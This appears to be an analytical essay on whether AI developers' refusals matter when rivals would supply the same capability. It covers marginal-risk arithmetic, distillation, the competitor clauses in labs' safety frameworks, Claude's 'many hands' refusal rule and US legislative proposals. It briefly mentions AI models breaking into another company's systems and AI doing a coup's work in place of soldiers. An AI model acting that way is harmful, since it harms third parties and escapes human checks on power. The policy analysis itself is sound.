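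Suppose 20 of the 100,000 people who ask a chatbot the same question intend serious harm. If the chatbot declines, five of the 20 still succeed with information they find elsewhere. If it answers, six succeed. The marginal risk of answering is one additional successful attacker, even though all six may have used the answer.

If an answer would save each of the other 99,980 people ten minutes, declining wastes nearly 17,000 hours. The chatbot should probably answer if the extra attacker could only deface a website, but it should decline if the attacker could kill many people, even though most of those it turns away are harmless and a quarter of the dangerous ones succeed anyway.

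Estimating how many people would give up after a refusal is difficult. If a chatbot withholds a fact that appears in every textbook, a textbook is a full substitute. But a model that adapts instructions to someone's equipment and corrects their mistakes may help far more than the same facts scattered across the web. An open-weight model with weak safeguards provides some of that help to people who can run it.

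The comparison also depends on what other developers have already released. If the chatbot in the example answers, six attackers succeed instead of five. A second developer could then compare its own model with that chatbot and decide that a seventh attacker is only a small addition. After five developers have made this kind of decision, ten attackers succeed, though no developer added more than one. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, or by asking what would happen if its rivals relied on the same argument.

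### How supplying a model helps its rivals

Measured lags can also understate how long a withheld capability would stay out of reach, because developers sold most of the models compared and rivals could learn from them. Rivals can do this through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600.

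Researchers at Berkeley found later that year that models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its knowledge or reasoning. But developers have since used far more data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved.

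If distillation helps even moderately, a developer that supplies a capability helps create the substitute it later cites as a reason for supplying it. Suppose a rival would need nine months to match a model alone but only five with access to the model's answers. Selling the model then brings the rival's version forward by four months. If that version has no safeguards, the harm it does in those four months counts against supplying the model, along with any harm from the original.

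Rivals can copy a model's capabilities by training on its answers, which is called distillation. This is a reason to withhold a model from everyone, or at least limit it to customers the developer has checked. Refusing a single customer does little to prevent distillation, because rivals can train on the answers other customers get. A model that declines dangerous requests gives rivals fewer dangerous answers to copy, but they can still learn general programming skills from it, which also help with cyberattacks.

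The Mythos case suggests that restricting access doesn't stop rivals for long. Within five months, Z.ai built a model that Anthropic considered comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. Z.ai may have learned from other closed models that were on sale, or it may have made most of the progress itself. Without knowing which, nobody can say how much longer Z.ai would have taken if other developers had restricted their models too.

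## What AI developers' own rules say about competitors

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe dangers they test for and which safeguards they will apply. Several frameworks also describe how other developers' conduct affects the company's decisions. The companies wrote these clauses before facing a particular customer's request, so the clauses are useful evidence of how far each company accepts the replaceability objection. But they are evidence only of what a company intends, and it can rewrite its policy.

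### Four competitor clauses

The main texts are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta introduced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

| Developer | Trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
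| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every close rival has strong safety measures | Anthropic must delay its most capable models until its own measures are good enough | A designated officer interprets the policy; the board approves changes to it |
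| Google DeepMind | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Google may treat the added risk of a release as low | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta | Comparable models exist inside or outside the company | Meta uses them to anticipate risks and choose safeguards | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the old version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest danger level, for cyberattacks.

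OpenAI's clause lets it "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" once it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has been careless. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI's own leaders judge whether it has met them, and the safety group can't block a decision. That group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and the conditions don't apply to these ordinary assessments.

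Google DeepMind comes closest to stating the replaceability objection. It reasons that if other models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this reasoning, or to remain safer than its competitors. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

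Meta has moved away from the argument that a competitor will supply the capability anyway. Under its first framework, in 2025, Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which it usually would not if a competitor had a comparable model. Under the current version, Meta asks whether the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes measure the risk a model adds against the technology available at a fixed date, so that a rival's release can't make a capability seem less dangerous. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests imagining a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A rival's release may still change which safeguards the company thinks are worthwhile.

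### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. However, a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

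Anthropic replaced the promise on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. It still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

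Two days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The company had accepted a version of the replaceability objection in its policy on pausing but rejected it when deciding on a contract. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic expected to lose its place at the frontier if it paused for long, whereas turning down one contract would not have that effect.

Anthropic now promises to delay only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. In a November 2026 securities filing, it said it had met its threshold for automated research, a judgment based on what it expected from future models. The promise may therefore soon matter in practice.

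Anthropic's policy differs most from OpenAI's clause when nobody knows how careful rivals are. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if the company has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, without committing to it.

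### If every developer had such a clause

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100. Company A scores 90, company B scores 80, and both have OpenAI's clause. A may drop to 81, but B can't go lower, because A is still more careful. If a third company enters with a score of 20, both may drop to 21. The clause can let the other companies lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one, though it doesn't start a race to the bottom by itself.

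OpenAI's condition about overall risk might stop the decline in safeguards sooner. But if each company assesses only its own adjustment, several small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Honest mistakes could also start a race. Suppose A and B each underestimate the other's score by 10 points. A thinks B is at 70 and moves to 71. B then thinks A is at 61 and moves to 62, A moves to 53, and so on. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful company. Better information about rivals would prevent this, and OpenAI promises to share evidence that its safeguards remain stronger than its rivals'.

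Open-weight models pose a particular problem because users can remove their safeguards. If developers relaxed their own safeguards against a given cyber danger whenever an open model caught up, those safeguards would last only about half a year, which is how far open models lag behind.

If every AI developer adopted Anthropic's clause, its effect would depend on how careful they were at the start. If they were all careful, each would have to match the others and the arrangement could last, but if they were all careless, the clause wouldn't require any of them to improve. A single careless company at the frontier would also release all the others from the obligation to match. For example, if each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of demonstrating strong safety measures, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

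Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies even if its competitors aren't careful. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so with a five-month lead, Anthropic would delay for less than five months. That could still be enough time to fix a known fault or let defenders prepare.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. If every developer did the same, cheap improvements would spread quickly, but expensive ones, such as stopping development, would not.

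The best defence of conditional promises is that companies are more likely to keep them. A developer that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do may abandon the promise when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic abandoned its promise before stopping had become expensive. But a conditional promise is useful only if outsiders can tell when the condition has been met, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge this itself.

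### Claude and the "many hands"

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also covers refusals by the model itself. Claude weighs its counterfactual impact along with how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and whether it would cause the harm directly or contribute from a distance. A few requests are exempt from this weighing. For instance, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if another model would.

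The constitution gives a separate argument for refusing such requests. People trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees. When enough of them refused, the attempt failed. Anthropic worries that AI could do their work and remove this check. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" such an attempt needs and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

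Individual soldiers are replaceable too, so the argument depends on enough soldiers refusing that replacements run out. A general who needs 1,000 soldiers and has 1,100 can replace the first 100 who refuse, but not the 101st. Copies of an AI model don't run out in the same way. If one developer's model will do the work of all 1,000 soldiers, refusals by five other developers' models won't stop the general.

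If a capable rival's model complies, the argument therefore fails as a prediction that Claude's refusal alone would prevent a seizure of power. The refusal could still matter if Claude were already running systems that the plotters needed. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon months, while a coup usually succeeds or fails within days. Plotters who planned ahead could install a compliant model first, but that would take time and might attract attention.

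The check would also be stronger if every frontier developer trained its models to refuse, at least until an open-weight model could do the work. One developer's rule would then contribute to a shared defence, much as one soldier's refusal does. Anthropic may also not want its model to take part, whatever its rivals do.

Two limits in the constitution make Claude a weaker check than a human soldier. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream, generally available models, but governments may use specialised versions such as Claude Gov. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, whereas a soldier who refuses an order can warn the public too.

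### Whether Anthropic's example spread

Safety frameworks offer a rare chance to see whether other companies follow one company's restraint, because the dates and texts are public. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI adopted one on December 18 that year, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to do so in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

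Some of these companies learned from each other. OpenAI notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it choose which dangers to track. But governments were also pushing companies to publish frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, so several might have done so without Anthropic's example.

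The frameworks may have their most lasting effect on the law. GovAI credits them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though it lets them choose much of what they promise. The requirement applies to Anthropic's large competitors too, whatever they think of its policy.

Promises to stop have been less stable. OpenAI also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic then gave up its own promise after 29 months. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier.

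OpenAI's promise seems to have had some effect. In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, the company disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold and describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that level. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

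OpenAI, which had a written duty to stop, paused, while the company without one carried on. The written duty may not explain the difference, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, which might have led to a pause under any policy. OpenAI also continued some training and announced that it would revise the framework. Still, the episode shows that a leading developer can slow down for a while without waiting for its rivals.

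Other parts of the frameworks have become stricter. In 2026 Google added lower danger levels that trigger precautions earlier, and Anthropic gave an independent trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Developers have been much more willing to copy and keep each other's rules about testing and disclosure than rules that could stop their work.

### Rules that bind everyone

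The companies increasingly say they need common rules. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes a starting point. Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to settle such rules among themselves.

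The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these steps requires a company to refuse a customer or hold back a model. But credible audits could give companies the evidence about rivals' safeguards that they need to apply clauses like Anthropic's.

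Congress was considering three major proposals in early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to the publication Transformer. They differ in what else they would require:

| Proposal | Main further provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
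| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers would host government evaluators and be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

If the government blocked a type of model, no American developer could lawfully supply it. The effect might be delayed, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. An American regulator also couldn't recall a foreign open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

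These proposals would do less to settle a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. The regulator would belong to the same executive branch that demanded "any lawful use", so it would be unlikely to block something the military wanted. To stop the Pentagon from choosing a more willing supplier, Congress would have to restrict the use itself, as Senator Slotkin's bill on surveillance and autonomous weapons would.
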